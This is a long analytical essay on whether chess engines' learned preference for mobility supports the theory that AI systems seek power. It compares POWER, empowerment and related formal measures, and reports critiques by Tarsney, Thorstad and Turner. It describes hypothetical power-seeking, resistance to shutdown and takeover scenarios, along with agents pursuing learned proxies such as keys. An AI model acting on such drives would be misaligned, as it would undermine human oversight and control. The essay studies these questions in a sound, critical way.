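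The statistical evidence goes back to Slater, who treated the number of legal moves as a player's degrees of freedom. In *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility*, he charted this number for both players throughout games and found that the curves corresponded closely with the strategic advantage. He noted that checkmate reduces the opponent's degrees of freedom to zero, and that a series of checks is dangerous because it brings them close to zero.

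Dap Hartmann extended this work to grandmaster games in 1987. According to Levene and Fenner, he found a strong correlation between the number of choices players had per move and the proportion of games they won. They add that Hartmann and his predecessors summarised individual moves and did not test whether a lead in mobility over several consecutive moves is associated with winning. Domination requires such a lead, so it is partly conjecture that the statistics fit the theorem.

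These correlations don't show whether mobility causes wins, because extra material also brings extra moves. In *Challenging that Mobility is Fundamental* (1987), Jan Eric Larsson accepted the correlation but disputed that mobility is fundamental, and proposed other definitions he thought more useful.

The mobility assumption may fail in other games. In *An Answer*, a reply to a reader's question, Beal (1994) expected random search to help in essentially all games that people like to play, except perhaps Go, where both players have nearly the same legal moves. He suggested that the effect might return if the program also counted captured stones, which are part of the score under some rules, but he had not tried it.

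### The argument that mobility is useful for any goal

Some discussions of instrumental convergence cite the experiment as evidence that mobility is useful whatever a player's goal. On this view, random scores are an arbitrary goal, unrelated to checkmate, yet searching with them still leads to mobile positions. The general usefulness of mobility would then explain why it matters in chess and in similar games, including variants with the opposite aim, such as antichess.

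Two-ply search with random scores favours moves that allow fewer replies, because the opponent picks the reply with the lowest score and having more replies tends to make that score lower. In the earlier example, minimax chooses the move with 4 replies with probability 1/3. One version of the argument wrongly describes the search as choosing each move in proportion to the number of replies it allows, which would make that probability 2/3. This description would be right if the program chose both moves itself, or if the opponent were trying to help it.

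Under the same version, the deepest searches should favour the branch with the most final positions. This can also fail. In Levene and Fenner's second example, the move with 2 final positions beats the move with 6.

Part of the argument still holds after these corrections. More options help a player who wants the highest random score and makes the last choice. If scores are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the best of 3 averages 0.75 and the best of 6 averages about 0.86. Alexander Turner's theorems about power-seeking develop this idea for a single agent with many possible goals. In a two-player game, the opponent's options count against the player, so the player benefits from having more options than the opponent, and a position with many choices for both sides may be worse than a quiet one.

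The larger difficulty is that the argument combines two separate facts. Random scores produce mobile play because of how minimax handles trees, and mobile play wins at chess because of the rules of chess. Random scores would still produce mobile play in a game where mobile play loses. A good test would be to repeat Beal and Smith's experiment on the 13 games in which Stephenson and colleagues found it best to prefer fewer moves. If the random program lost to the zero-scoring one, it would still prefer mobility as it does in chess, but the preference would hurt it.

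Random scores also don't last as long as a goal. A player with an odd goal, such as getting a knight to a1, has it for the whole game and can use its freedom of movement to get there. A program that draws new scores before every move may keep its options open for a target that is gone one move later, so it never gets to use them to reach that target. When it wins, it does so because having many options also tends to help with checkmate.

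### A preference that nothing stores

The random program seems to value mobility, judging only by its moves. An observer could predict many of them by counting the moves available to each side. The program would still favour mobility where it was no longer useful, unless the search reached the end of the game. A program using Shannon's formula would look similar in both respects.

In a one-ply search, Shannon's formula still favours mobile positions because its score includes a mobility coefficient, but the random program has no preference. The preference that the random program shows in deeper searches would stay the same if the rules changed, since training on wins and losses did not set it. The program neither stores a value for mobility nor calculates that mobility helps to win, so it seems wrong to say that it values mobility, except as shorthand for a pattern in its choices.

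Every evaluation function makes errors, and to the extent that these errors behave like random numbers, minimax will favour lines that give its own side more chances of a favourable error. A search engine could therefore choose mobile positions more often than its evaluation function justifies, which matters when other engines' moves are used as evidence. Beal and Smith concluded from the random-score effect that a programmer who adds a term to an evaluation function should test it against a small random term, because a weak new term might improve on having no term and still be no better than a random one.

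McGrath and colleagues read the output of AlphaZero's value network without search and still found a weight on mobility, so search cannot be the direct cause of the network's preference. Training could in principle store a preference that search produced. Beal and Smith proposed a learning method for unfamiliar games that would do this deliberately. The program would search with random scores, train an evaluation function to imitate the resulting values, replace the random scores with that function, and repeat. The first function trained this way would value mobility for reasons unrelated to winning.

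AlphaZero's policy network also learns from search, so some of its early preferences might have arisen this way. The evidence suggests that any such effect was small. Early in training, the policy network had little preference among first moves, and the value network put no reliable weight on mobility. The search also averages results, which weakens the influence of extreme scores. A more direct test would measure how much the policy network's favoured moves change each side's mobility during the first few thousand training steps, before the value network has learned that mobile positions tend to win.

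## Mobility compared with formal measures of power

Counting legal moves is a crude way to measure a player's options. Researchers in AI safety and robotics have proposed measures that apply to any agent. One is POWER, which averages how well an agent could do over many possible goals. Another is empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can affect what it later observes. If chess mobility closely tracked either one, an engine's preference for mobility would look more like a preference for power in general.

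### POWER and the symmetry argument

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, defined the POWER of a state s as

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function, which assigns a number to every state, and the average is over a chosen distribution of these functions. V*(s) is the highest total reward under R that the agent can expect from state s onwards. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The formula subtracts the current state's reward because the agent can no longer affect it, and the factor in front converts the total into an average per step.

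Suppose a state leads to three outcomes, and the agent picks one and stays there for good. If the rewards are independent, uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, the state's POWER is the expected value of the highest reward, which is 3/4. With only one outcome, POWER is 1/2. With n outcomes it is n / (n + 1), so the second outcome adds 1/6 and the thirtieth adds about a thousandth. Hand-written mobility tables similarly tend to add less for each additional move.

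The theorems about POWER rest on a symmetry argument and don't depend on uniformly distributed rewards. Suppose going left leads to outcome A, and going right leads to a choice between B and C. Going left is strictly best only if A has the highest reward. If we then swap the rewards of A and B, going right becomes best. Every reward function that favours left therefore has a partner that favours right, and the functions that give C the highest reward also favour right. If the three rewards are 1, 2 and 3, left is best in two of the six possible assignments and right in four.

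Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among all the rearrangements of a reward function, which the action with more options can't lose. Their general theorem requires the futures available after one action to contain a copy of those available after the other, with some states swapped. Few environments meet this condition exactly, but for an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward, it is enough to compare the final states or cycles it can reach. In Pac-Man, for example, a player about to be caught by a ghost can reach only one "game over" state by going left, but thousands of final states or cycles by going right. Going right is therefore best for most reward functions, even though most of them don't resemble the game's score.

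An action that leads to a state with more POWER isn't always more likely to be optimal. In one of the paper's examples, the first action leads to a state with access to three final outcomes and a POWER of 3/4, and the second leads to a state with access to two of the same outcomes and a POWER of 2/3. The second action is optimal for two thirds of reward functions, because going through the first state is a detour unless the third outcome has the highest reward.

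### What an opponent changes

The theorems allow for an opponent with a fixed strategy, whose moves can be treated as part of the environment. An opponent who wants the player to fail is different, because swapping the rewards also changes the opponent's moves. Suppose that after the player goes right, such an opponent chooses between B and C. Going right is then better only if both B and C beat A, which happens in two of the six assignments instead of four, so the extra outcome is now a disadvantage.

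The next table gives the player's expected reward when the rewards are again random numbers between 0 and 1.

| Who chooses | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Nobody, as there is only one outcome | 0.50 |
| The player, among three outcomes | 0.75 |
| The opponent, among three outcomes | 0.25 |
| The player among three moves, then the opponent among three replies to each | 0.42 |
| The opponent among three moves, then the player among three replies to each | 0.58 |

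In the fourth row, the player has three moves and the game has nine possible outcomes, but the player does worse than with no choice. Shannon's formula and the domination theorem both count the opponent's options against the player, but POWER for a single agent has no term for the opponent's options. Turner and colleagues did not settle when agents that seek POWER tend to take it from others.

Jacob Stavrianos and Turner extended the definition to games with several players in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (2021). A player's POWER is the best expected reward the player could get against the others' actual strategies, averaged over the player's possible goals. In games where the rewards always add up to the same total, the sum of the players' POWERs is at least that total. The sum equals the total only when every player is already making the best response for every goal.

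Chess is one of his examples. Suppose a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, and two beginners play so badly that a perfect player would always beat either of them. Each beginner then has a POWER of 1, because a winning reply to the other's play exists, and their POWER sums to 2. If both players respond perfectly to each other, the sum is 0. Mistakes raise the total because each one counts twice, for the player who could have avoided it and for the opponent who could have exploited it.

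Under this definition, the same chess position gives a player more POWER against a weak opponent than against a strong one, although the number of legal moves is the same. The player's own skill doesn't matter, since POWER assumes perfect play. Turner and colleagues see a problem with this assumption, which implies that anyone who buys a lottery ticket has the power to win, because some choice of numbers will win. They therefore also define a version for limited agents, which uses the policy the agent would actually follow for each goal. This version better matches Beal and Smith's learned piece values, which depended on how well the program played.

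### POWER for two agents on a grid

Edouard Harris and colleagues measured POWER in small simulated grids that an agent moves through cell by cell. In a maze, an agent that cared almost only about its next step (γ = 0.01) had roughly equal POWER at every junction and less in dead ends. For an agent that cared about the distant future (γ = 0.99), POWER was concentrated in a few cells near the centre of the maze.

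A count of legal moves resembles the short-sighted measure. On an otherwise empty chessboard, a knight has two moves from a corner and eight from the centre. It can reach any square within six moves from a corner and within four from the centre, so both measures favour the centre for a knight. A rook has 14 moves from every square of an otherwise empty board, so its move count doesn't help decide where to place it.

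Harris and colleagues then put two agents, called a human and an AI, on a grid of nine cells. Each agent's reward depended on where both of them stood. The human first learned the best policy for each possible reward function while the AI moved at random. The AI then learned its best policy while the human's stayed fixed. Each agent's POWER was its average result over many pairs of reward functions.

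When the two agents always had the same reward function, the human had the most POWER with both agents in the centre. It had slightly more with the AI in the centre and itself in a corner (0.921) than with the positions reversed (0.914). When the reward functions were independent, the human had the most POWER in the centre with the AI in a corner. The correlation between the two agents' POWER across positions was then about −0.5, so they were competing over positions even though their goals were unrelated. This negative relationship disappeared only when the correlation between their rewards reached about 0.2.

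Some of this competition comes from the design, because the human's policy can't adapt to the trained AI. The agents could also pass through each other, unlike chess pieces, which block each other. Harris and colleagues later used a larger grid and forbade the agents to share a cell. In the small-grid experiments, the agents' goals ranged from independent to identical. Chess players have opposite goals, so an opponent's options are probably even more harmful in chess.

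A reader asked how the definition would apply to chess or Go, where control of the centre seems to be a kind of power. Harris replied that it isn't very useful for evenly matched opponents, because it assumes that one side learns far faster than the other. He did suspect that POWER would often be high in positions with high mobility if one player moved at random and the other's possible goals concerned material. This was a guess based on informal results, and it is more likely to hold against a random opponent, who seldom punishes a player for spreading its pieces over the board. Even if the guess is right, it wouldn't show that mobility tracks POWER against a competent opponent.

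### Empowerment

Empowerment needs no goals at all. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, describe it as a measure of preparedness. Most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open, and the measure is meant to capture this preference for being able to do things. The definition is

empowerment(s) = maximum over p(a) of I(A; S′)

where A is the agent's action or sequence of actions, S′ is what it observes afterwards, and I is their mutual information, the number of bits that the observation reveals about the action. The maximum is over all ways of choosing actions at random. If a choice between two buttons has no effect on what the agent sees, its empowerment is 0. If each button reliably turns on a different light, it is 1 bit, and if the wrong light comes on a tenth of the time, it is 0.53 bits.

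In a world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinct states the agent can reach. White has 20 legal first moves in chess, all leading to different positions, so White's empowerment over one move is the logarithm of its mobility, log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits.

Black's reply doesn't reduce White's empowerment here, which stays at 4.32 bits whether Black is a beginner or a champion, because White's first move can still be identified from the position after any reply. Replies reduce empowerment only when they make it harder to tell which action was taken. If White observes only whether the game ends in a win, a draw or a loss, empowerment is at most log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. It is then 0 in a lost position against a perfect opponent, because every move leads to a loss.

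Salge and colleagues report that most calculations over several steps assume the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance. A chess player can't do this, because Black's reply may make White's planned second move illegal. A more suitable version lets later actions depend on what the agent has seen.

Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, used empowerment to control an enemy character in a dungeon game. The character picks the action with the highest expected value of

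0.5 · own empowerment − 0.5 · player's empowerment + 0.1 · transfer empowerment

Transfer empowerment measures how much the character's actions affect what the player observes, and it keeps the character close enough to the player to interfere. The calculation looks three steps ahead and, unlike minimax, assumes that the player moves at random.

Without the third term, and looking only one move ahead, this formula would score a chess position by half the logarithm of the ratio of the two sides' legal move counts. In the Danish Gambit position, where White has 48 moves and Black has 29, the logarithm is 0.73 bits before halving. Cutting the opponent from two moves to one would count as much as cutting them from 40 to 20, whereas Shannon's flat 0.1 per move counts the second change twenty times as much as the first. The logarithmic version, like Stockfish's mobility tables, fits AlphaZero's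 knight sacrifice better than Shannon's flat weight does.

The enemy character blocked the player's way, dodged attacks and pushed the player into lava, although nobody had programmed these tactics. When Guckelsberger and colleagues let it heal the player, it still pushed the player into the lava, but then kept the player alive with too little health to get back, because being able to affect the player added to its own empowerment. When they gave its own empowerment less weight, it let the player die. They didn't measure how often the character won, but the example shows that controlling an opponent can differ from defeating one. A chess program with the same formula might keep its opponent cramped for as long as possible and never give checkmate, since checkmate ends the game and leaves the winner with no moves either. Salge and colleagues note more generally that a program that maximises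 empowerment won't look for a desired goal state where empowerment is low.

### Influence without attainable goals

In November 2026, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, proved how empowerment relates to a measure based on goals. They studied a person helped by a robot that doesn't know the person's goal. For each possible goal g, let C(g) be the probability that the person would achieve g by pursuing it. In its simplest form, the person's individual power is

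individual power = log₂ [C(g₁) + C(g₂) + …]

With four goals that are all certain to succeed, it is 2 bits. Between this measure and empowerment, they place goal revelation, the number of bits that an observer could learn about the person's goal by watching what happens. They proved that

lower bound from individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ empowerment

as long as no course of events can satisfy two goals at once. A person who can achieve many different goals must therefore have a certain amount of empowerment, but high empowerment doesn't guarantee that any goal is achievable.

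In one example, a person has three steps and a board of seven switches. At each step, the person can flip one switch or do nothing, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible courses of events, and empowerment is 9 bits. But the switches are unrelated to the person's four goals, none of which is achievable. The robot could instead freeze the switches and let the person reach any of the four goals. Empowerment would then be 3.70 bits, so a robot that maximised the person's empowerment would choose the situation with the working switches.

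The two measures can also disagree in randomly generated environments. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 environments with 50 states each, and the rank correlation between empowerment and the lower bound from individual power averaged 0.58. All of the person's influence was relevant to the goals because every outcome was a possible goal, so one would expect less agreement in a richer world.

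Many chess moves are like the switches, because they change the position without changing who will win. If winning is the only goal in the list, individual power is the logarithm of the probability of winning. Ignoring draws, it would rank positions in the same order as a perfectly accurate value network. POWER behaves the same way, because averaging over a single reward function gives the position's value under that function. With one goal, these measures therefore become evaluations of who is winning, and mobility matters only as evidence of that.

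Unlike the agents in Turner's theorems, AlphaZero trains on one goal, so the weight on mobility in its value output reflects what helps to win at chess. To estimate POWER, researchers would have to train versions with many different goals on the same board and average their evaluations. The theorems concern most rearrangements of a reward function, and in chess such a rearrangement would turn some checkmates into losses and some ordinary draws into wins. The actual rules are one of these arrangements and may be an exception to what holds for most of them.

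### Three positions where the counts mislead

Three simple endings show how the number of legal moves can differ from what matters in chess.

| | White | Black | To move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook ending | Ka1, Rh1 | Kd5 | White |
| Pawn ending | Kd5, pawn e4 | Kf4, pawn e5 | Either side |
| Queen ending | Kc6, Qb1 | Ka8 | White |

In the rook ending, White has 16 legal moves, three with the king and 13 with the rook. They lead to 16 different positions, so White's empowerment over one move is exactly 4 bits. But every move wins with correct play afterwards, because Black can't attack the rook in time. White would still win if any 15 of the moves were illegal for one turn.

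The pawn ending is an example of zugzwang, a position where a player would be fine if they could pass, but any move gives them a worse result. Each king protects its own pawn and attacks the opponent's. If White is to move, the king has five legal moves, and all of them abandon the pawn on e4. Black then captures it and later promotes the remaining pawn. If Black is to move, Black also has five legal moves and loses in the same way. Material, pawn weaknesses and mobility are all equal, so Shannon's formula gives 0 whoever is to move.

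If the player to move had no legal moves, the game would be a draw by stalemate, so having five moves here is worse than having none. This contradicts the assumption that a player with some legal moves is better off than a player with none. It doesn't contradict the idea that an extra option never hurts the player who has it, because an option to pass would save the game. A measure of power that allowed the player to stay put, as the grid experiments did, would not show the harm of having to move.

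In the queen ending, Black's only legal move would be to a7, and White can prevent it with queen to b7, which is checkmate, or queen to b6, which is stalemate. Both moves reduce Black's mobility from one to zero, but they don't change Black's empowerment over one move, because a player with only one legal move already has an empowerment of zero.

A symmetry argument would treat the checkmate and the stalemate as final states whose rewards could be swapped. The rules of chess fix those rewards, and the whole value of White's position depends on the difference between them. But zugzwang and stalemate occur mostly in endgames, so they don't make mobility useless in an ordinary middlegame. They are better evidence that mobility's value comes from the rules than that its value is small.

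### How much of mobility and material they explain

A piece's material value also partly reflects how many options it has. On an empty board, a queen has more moves than a rook, which has more than a knight. The next table compares piece values with the average number of moves over all 64 squares and with the average empowerment over one move. For each measure, a second column rescales the figures so that the knight is worth 3.

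| Piece | Average moves | Rescaled | Average empowerment | Rescaled | Usual value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 5.25 | 3 | 2.28 bits | 3 | 3 |
| Bishop | 8.75 | 5 | 3.10 bits | 4.1 | 3 |
| Rook | 14 | 8 | 3.81 bits | 5.0 | 5 |
| Queen | 22.75 | 13 | 4.50 bits | 5.9 | 9 |

Neither measure reproduces the usual values, which are close to those that AlphaZero learned. The number of moves overvalues the rook and queen, and empowerment undervalues the queen. Both overvalue the bishop, perhaps because neither accounts for it reaching only half the squares. Empowerment also depends on how many moves ahead one looks. After exactly ten moves, a knight or bishop could be on any of 32 squares (5 bits), and a rook or queen on any of 64 (6 bits). Turner and colleagues criticise empowerment for requiring this kind of arbitrary choice.

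An option count is incomplete partly because it leaves out the goal of the game. A king and rook can force checkmate against a lone king, but a king and a single knight or bishop can't. A pawn usually has one or two moves, and much of its value comes from the chance that it will become a queen. An option count that covered enough future moves would include the promotion, but it would still have to account for the queen's usefulness in giving checkmate.

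POWER helps explain why material is usually a more lasting advantage than mobility. Turner and colleagues suggest that most goals make it unwise for an agent to smash a vase immediately, because it loses options it can't get back. Captures are similarly hard to reverse, since a lost piece can be replaced only by promoting a pawn, whereas a blocked bishop may regain its diagonal when a pawn moves. A far-sighted measure of options should therefore put more weight on losing a piece than on having it blocked.

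POWER and empowerment capture well how choices in chess help the player who makes them and hurt the opponent, and how each extra choice tends to add less than the one before. They also capture how losing material permanently removes options. They don't determine how much a particular option is worth, because that depends on whether it helps to give checkmate. A learned evaluation is useful mainly because it estimates that worth, so mobility in chess is at best a rough and local stand-in for POWER or empowerment.

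## Whether board-game valuations are evidence about power-seeking in general

Mobility is only a rough stand-in for power, but the way the engines learned to value it could still be relevant to power-seeking. Self-play rewarded AlphaZero only for game results, yet its evaluations came to reflect material and mobility. If training on other tasks similarly teaches an AI system to value money, computing power or influence over people, the system could seek power without working out that power would be useful.

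### How a means could become a drive

Instrumental convergence doesn't require a stored preference. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates this with air travel. People buy plane tickets because they want to go somewhere, and they don't need a separate drive to buy tickets. Likewise, a program that maximises the number of paperclips would gather metal and energy just by following the plan it expects to yield the most paperclips. If it also valued metal for its own sake, it could make fewer paperclips, because it might keep metal it could have used to make them.

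According to the article, separate drives can also arise, as human curiosity did. Our ancestors learned by reinforcement and did little planning for a long period of evolution, and people now want to know things for their own sake. A program that doesn't understand what a computer is could similarly acquire a drive for computing power. If it did better whenever its programmers gave it more, training would reinforce the behaviour connected with the improvement.

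Alexander Turner, who devised the POWER measure, makes a related argument in *Intrinsic Power-Seeking*. People will train AI systems to complete tasks reliably, and many tasks involve gaining some kind of power, so training will keep reinforcing steps that gain power. Turner thinks there is a decent chance that the circuits this strengthens will prioritise power for the system's own sake, and not just for the user's benefit. This could happen without the system ever reasoning about why power is useful.

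*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys in a simple game. When researchers put it in an environment with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. The keys had been useful only as a means of opening chests, but the agent kept pursuing them where they no longer served that purpose.

The chess evidence supports the early steps of Turner's argument. Beal and Smith's program learned values for its pieces from wins and losses alone, and Leela's network has a preference for safe moves that can override a win it has already found. An Arbital article argues against inferring a similar preference from watching a chess program defend its pawns, namely a drive to protect them so strong that the program would refuse to give one up even for checkmate. According to the article, modern engines play so well that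 a person can't tell their moves from those most likely to win, and anyone who could spot a bias towards protecting pawns would know how to improve on the engine's moves.

Sandmann and colleagues found such a bias in Leela's network, and weakening that bias helped the network solve more puzzles. Arbital's description still fits the complete engine fairly well, because search recovers nearly all the winning moves that the network discards. Stored preferences therefore seem to matter most when a system has little opportunity to calculate.

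Turner's last step has less support. A commenter on *Intrinsic power-seeking* objected that every system eventually has to stop deliberating and act. A muscle contracts whenever a nerve signals it, but the movement still serves a larger purpose. In a reply relayed by another reader, Turner said that the small circuits have no desires of their own, and that the claim is about the whole agent, which would seek power even when no larger plan required it. The whole network produces Leela's safe moves, so they are the right kind of evidence, but they could still come from a rule of thumb for winning that fails in unusual positions.

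The chess networks also lack the kind of "self" that Turner's conclusion requires. In self-play, the same network moves for White and then for Black, so it learns that mobility is good for whichever side it is playing, which is different from valuing its own freedom of action as a program.

### The closed-world objection

A chess engine can only choose from a fixed list of moves on a fixed board, so however highly its evaluation scores control, it can control only squares and pieces. Engines have played better than any human for about two decades without trying to acquire money or resist being switched off, and there was never any reason to expect them to. AlphaZero would play better with more computing power, but its network receives no information about its hardware and cannot request an upgrade. The harmlessness of chess engines is therefore weak evidence about systems that can act outside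 a game.

Chess is also zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is always the other's loss. A network can learn to put weight on restricting its opponent because this helps it win, without having any general tendency to dominate others. An engineer who trained a program to manage a warehouse would have no similar reason to expect it to restrict its customers.

One reply is that the closed world of a board game limits what a system can come to value, but not how training stores that value. A language model that can send messages and run programs can affect real accounts and people. If the same kind of training gave it a stored preference for access or influence, it could act on that preference. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the engines evidence about how systems learn, not about what other systems will learn to value.

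How far the process carries over depends partly on how much guidance training provides. In self-play chess, the result comes at the end of a long game, and the program can reach it by any means it finds. A language model trained to imitate human text gets feedback on every word, which constrains it much more. Turner wrote in October 2024 that AI had turned out "friendlier and softer" than expected because it learned language and general concepts rather than emerging from zero-sum simulated games.

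However, OpenAI had just released o1, a language model trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. This training rewards whatever reasoning leads to better answers, so it is closer to how chess engines learn than imitation is. The counterargument is that a system can't practically learn year-long projects from feedback given only at the end. Developers will need to give feedback more often, which should keep any instrumental goals close to the training task. KataGo learned faster when it also predicted who would own each point, which is some evidence that detailed feedback is useful, but Wu didn't test whether such feedback restrains a program's choice of means.

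### Why no single ranking by power exists

Even if training does instil a preference for useful means, there might be no single kind of power that every agent would want more of. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) studies agents that maximise expected utility but whose goals are unknown. It represents an agent's position as the set of lotteries the agent can choose between, where a lottery gives each possible outcome a probability. An observer who hasn't yet learned the agent's goals treats all outcomes alike, rules out no set of preferences, and assumes only that the agent prefers some outcomes to others.

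Tarsney then defines four ways in which one position can give more power than another.

| Sense of "more power" | What the stronger position offers | How likely the agent is to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | All the weaker position's lotteries, and others | More than 50% |
| Interiority | The same, with room to shift probability in every direction | 100% |
| Inclusion after relabelling | A larger set once some outcomes swap names | At least 50% |
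| Interiority after relabelling | The same, with room to shift probability in every direction | More than 50% |

These results support part of the case for instrumental convergence. Money and energy are similar to a central position on the board if they help with any goal. Survival usually gives an agent more power than destruction does, because a surviving agent could get the same result as destruction by doing nothing. This argument requires the option to do nothing, which chess players don't have even in zugzwang, when passing would save them.

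Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so none of the four definitions applies. Tarsney proves that no better definition could fill every gap, using a pair of options that we can adapt to chess. Suppose a player may settle a game by one of two lotteries:

- The player rules out one result, and the other two become equally likely.
- The player picks one result, which gets a probability of 3/5, and the other two get 1/5 each.

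Suppose a player must choose between two lotteries. The first gives a win or a draw with equal probability, and the second gives a win 60 per cent of the time, a draw 20 per cent and a loss 20 per cent. A player who needs only a draw to win the tournament should take the first, because it rules out a loss. A player who needs a win should take the second. Someone who knew nothing about the players' needs could not say which lottery gave more power. Any complete ranking would have to put one lottery at least level with the other, and would then mispredict the choices of a population in which most players needed that other lottery.

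The weight that AlphaZero's network puts on mobility is at best evidence of how much mobility is worth, relative to other kinds of control, for one goal. It can't show what mobility is worth to agents with unknown goals, because its relative worth depends on the goal. For example, an engine trained under rules that counted a draw as a win should value safe positions more highly, even though the pieces would move the same way.

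Tarsney thinks this limitation matters much less for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty, because that power would put the agent in a nearly ideal position whatever it wants. If future AI systems face many rivals, and bids for power are risky and rule out other things they might want, instrumental convergence may be of little use for predicting their behavior. The essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* likewise links the classic arguments for AI risk to the assumption that AI systems could take over easily.

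In chess, a player with a forced win has a small-scale equivalent of near-absolute power. They can win, resign, or offer a draw that a losing opponent would normally accept, so they control the result almost completely. But the studies of mobility mostly cover modest advantages in unclear positions, and Tarsney's results are least predictive for modest advantages over strong rivals.

### How much power an agent would pursue

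Thorstad raises a different problem, which is that the argument for AI risk needs a much stronger claim than instrumental convergence usually makes. He separates three claims:

- **Goal Realization:** some means would help to achieve a wide range of goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those means.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

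Money helps people achieve many of their goals, but Thorstad points out that most people wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it. They also care about other people, fairness and the law. An argument that AI systems will find power useful therefore doesn't establish that they will harm everyone else to get it.

Board games provide some evidence for the first two claims, but only within games. Preferring to have more moves available helped on average in the games that Stephenson and colleagues tested, and AlphaZero's evaluations favour mobility. This evidence doesn't support the third claim. AlphaZero gives up pieces when that helps it win, and AlphaGo gave away territory when it was far ahead. This apparent restraint comes from a goal with an upper limit, since nothing on the board can make a certain win more certain.

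Goals outside games may have no such limit, even when they sound modest. Arbital gives the example of a program that has to keep a single button pressed. If its chance of success is 0.999, it could use the energy of another star to raise the chance to 0.9999. An engine also has no other values that might hold it back, so its behaviour isn't evidence about whether an AI system would have such values.

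Thorstad also doubts that Turner's theorem supports the catastrophic claim. The theorem counts how many rearrangements of a reward function favour keeping options open, but an agent acts on the values it actually has. Thorstad, for example, would rather help an old woman cross the street than rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more rearrangements that favour crime, but it doesn't make Thorstad much more likely to commit a crime.

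His second example is Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave, and where it can only count sheep. Under the theorem, most reward functions would favour Dreamland if it had enough states. If real agents behaved like that, designers could offer them Dreamland as an alternative to being shut down. But agents might recognise that the states are all much the same, and then the number of states would be a poor guide to what they choose. Chess has similar regions in blocked endings where a king can move through hundreds of positions that are all draws.

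Arbital concedes part of this objection, noting that if someone loves a particular oak tree, the fact that most other possible goals would favour cutting it down for wood is irrelevant to them. The article claims that power-seeking is the default, so designers will get it unless they make a deliberate effort to avoid it and succeed. Thorstad answers that training makes some values far more likely than others, and that capable systems understand what people mean. When he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

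A correct answer to a question about a plan is fairly weak evidence of how a system will act after training has rewarded the means. Leela's forgotten puzzles show that a system can contain the information needed to avoid a mistake and still make it. But Leela's network makes these mistakes in a single pass, and a system that deliberates for longer may correct more of its errors, as Leela does when it searches.

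### Turner's later view of his theorems

Turner has become a critic of his own result. The original paper by Turner and colleagues was about optimal policies, which are the best possible ways of earning a given reward. They expected later work to extend the theory to the policies that systems learn in practice. In May 2023, Turner added a note to an earlier post that had extended the theorems. He still thought its narrow technical claims were correct, but said the post was irrelevant to alignment in practice. In October 2024, he wrote that he sometimes fantasised about retracting the original paper so that it would stop misleading people about what training produces.

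His main reason is that the theorems treat reward as the agent's goal. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argues that reward usually acts as a signal that strengthens the computations that came before it. A system that learned this way need not have reward as its goal, or even represent it. For example, the chest-opening agent was rewarded for opening chests but learned to pursue keys.

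AlphaZero is a partial exception to Turner's criticism, because its search chooses moves to maximise an estimate of the game's result, which is what training rewards. The criticism applies more directly to Leela's policy network on its own, which learned to reproduce the conclusions of past searches and has no separate step for comparing the results of its moves.

Turner had already begun to replace the assumption of optimal play. *Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power*, a 2022 paper with Prasad Tadepalli, relies on retargetability, which means that changing a parameter, such as a reward function, can redirect what a decision-maker does. In the earlier example, with one outcome to the left and two to the right, an agent that seeks the lowest reward goes right in four of the six possible assignments of rewards, just as an agent that seeks the highest does. Both go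 right more often because their choices follow the rewards and more of the outcomes lie to the right, so the result doesn't require good judgement.

Turner says the 2022 paper's result covers agents that settle for any good enough option, agents that choose partly at random, and, under certain assumptions, agents that learn by reinforcement. He thinks it could apply to realistic training, though he still has reservations about how people reason from utility maximisation.

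AlphaZero's training is retargetable in an everyday sense. When Tomašev and colleagues changed a rule of chess, the same procedure produced a program that gave pawns a higher or lower value. Applying the theorem also requires showing that most possible targets favour positions with more options, and the nine variants are too few and too similar to chess to establish that.

Turner's other replacement is shard theory, which he developed with Quintin Pope in 2022. It describes a trained system's decisions as the product of many influences, called shards, that each become active in certain situations. People, for example, tend to care more about someone they can see. Turner and his colleagues looked for and found several situation-dependent goals in a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes. When they subtracted a direction linked to the cheese from the network's activations, it ignored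 the cheese and headed elsewhere.

Leela's network fits shard theory's description better than it fits that of a single-minded maximiser. One part of its computation finds a sacrifice, another favours safety, and the move depends on their relative strength. But Turner acknowledges that shard theory still has no formal version and calls it more of a frame than a theory. The same description could easily have been applied to Leela if safety had lost every time, so the fit is only mild support for shard theory.

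### What would have to carry over

Instrumental convergence is a claim about many goals, but each engine has only one. Arbital suggests a rough test, which is whether about 90 per cent of a large set of goals that short computer programs can describe favour the same strategy. The closest equivalent in board games is the survey by Stephenson and colleagues, but every program in it was trying to beat an opponent at a game people had designed. The survey moderately supports the idea that mobility is useful across games. It provides little evidence about goals unrelated to winning, and none about whether systems would learn on their own to value mobility.

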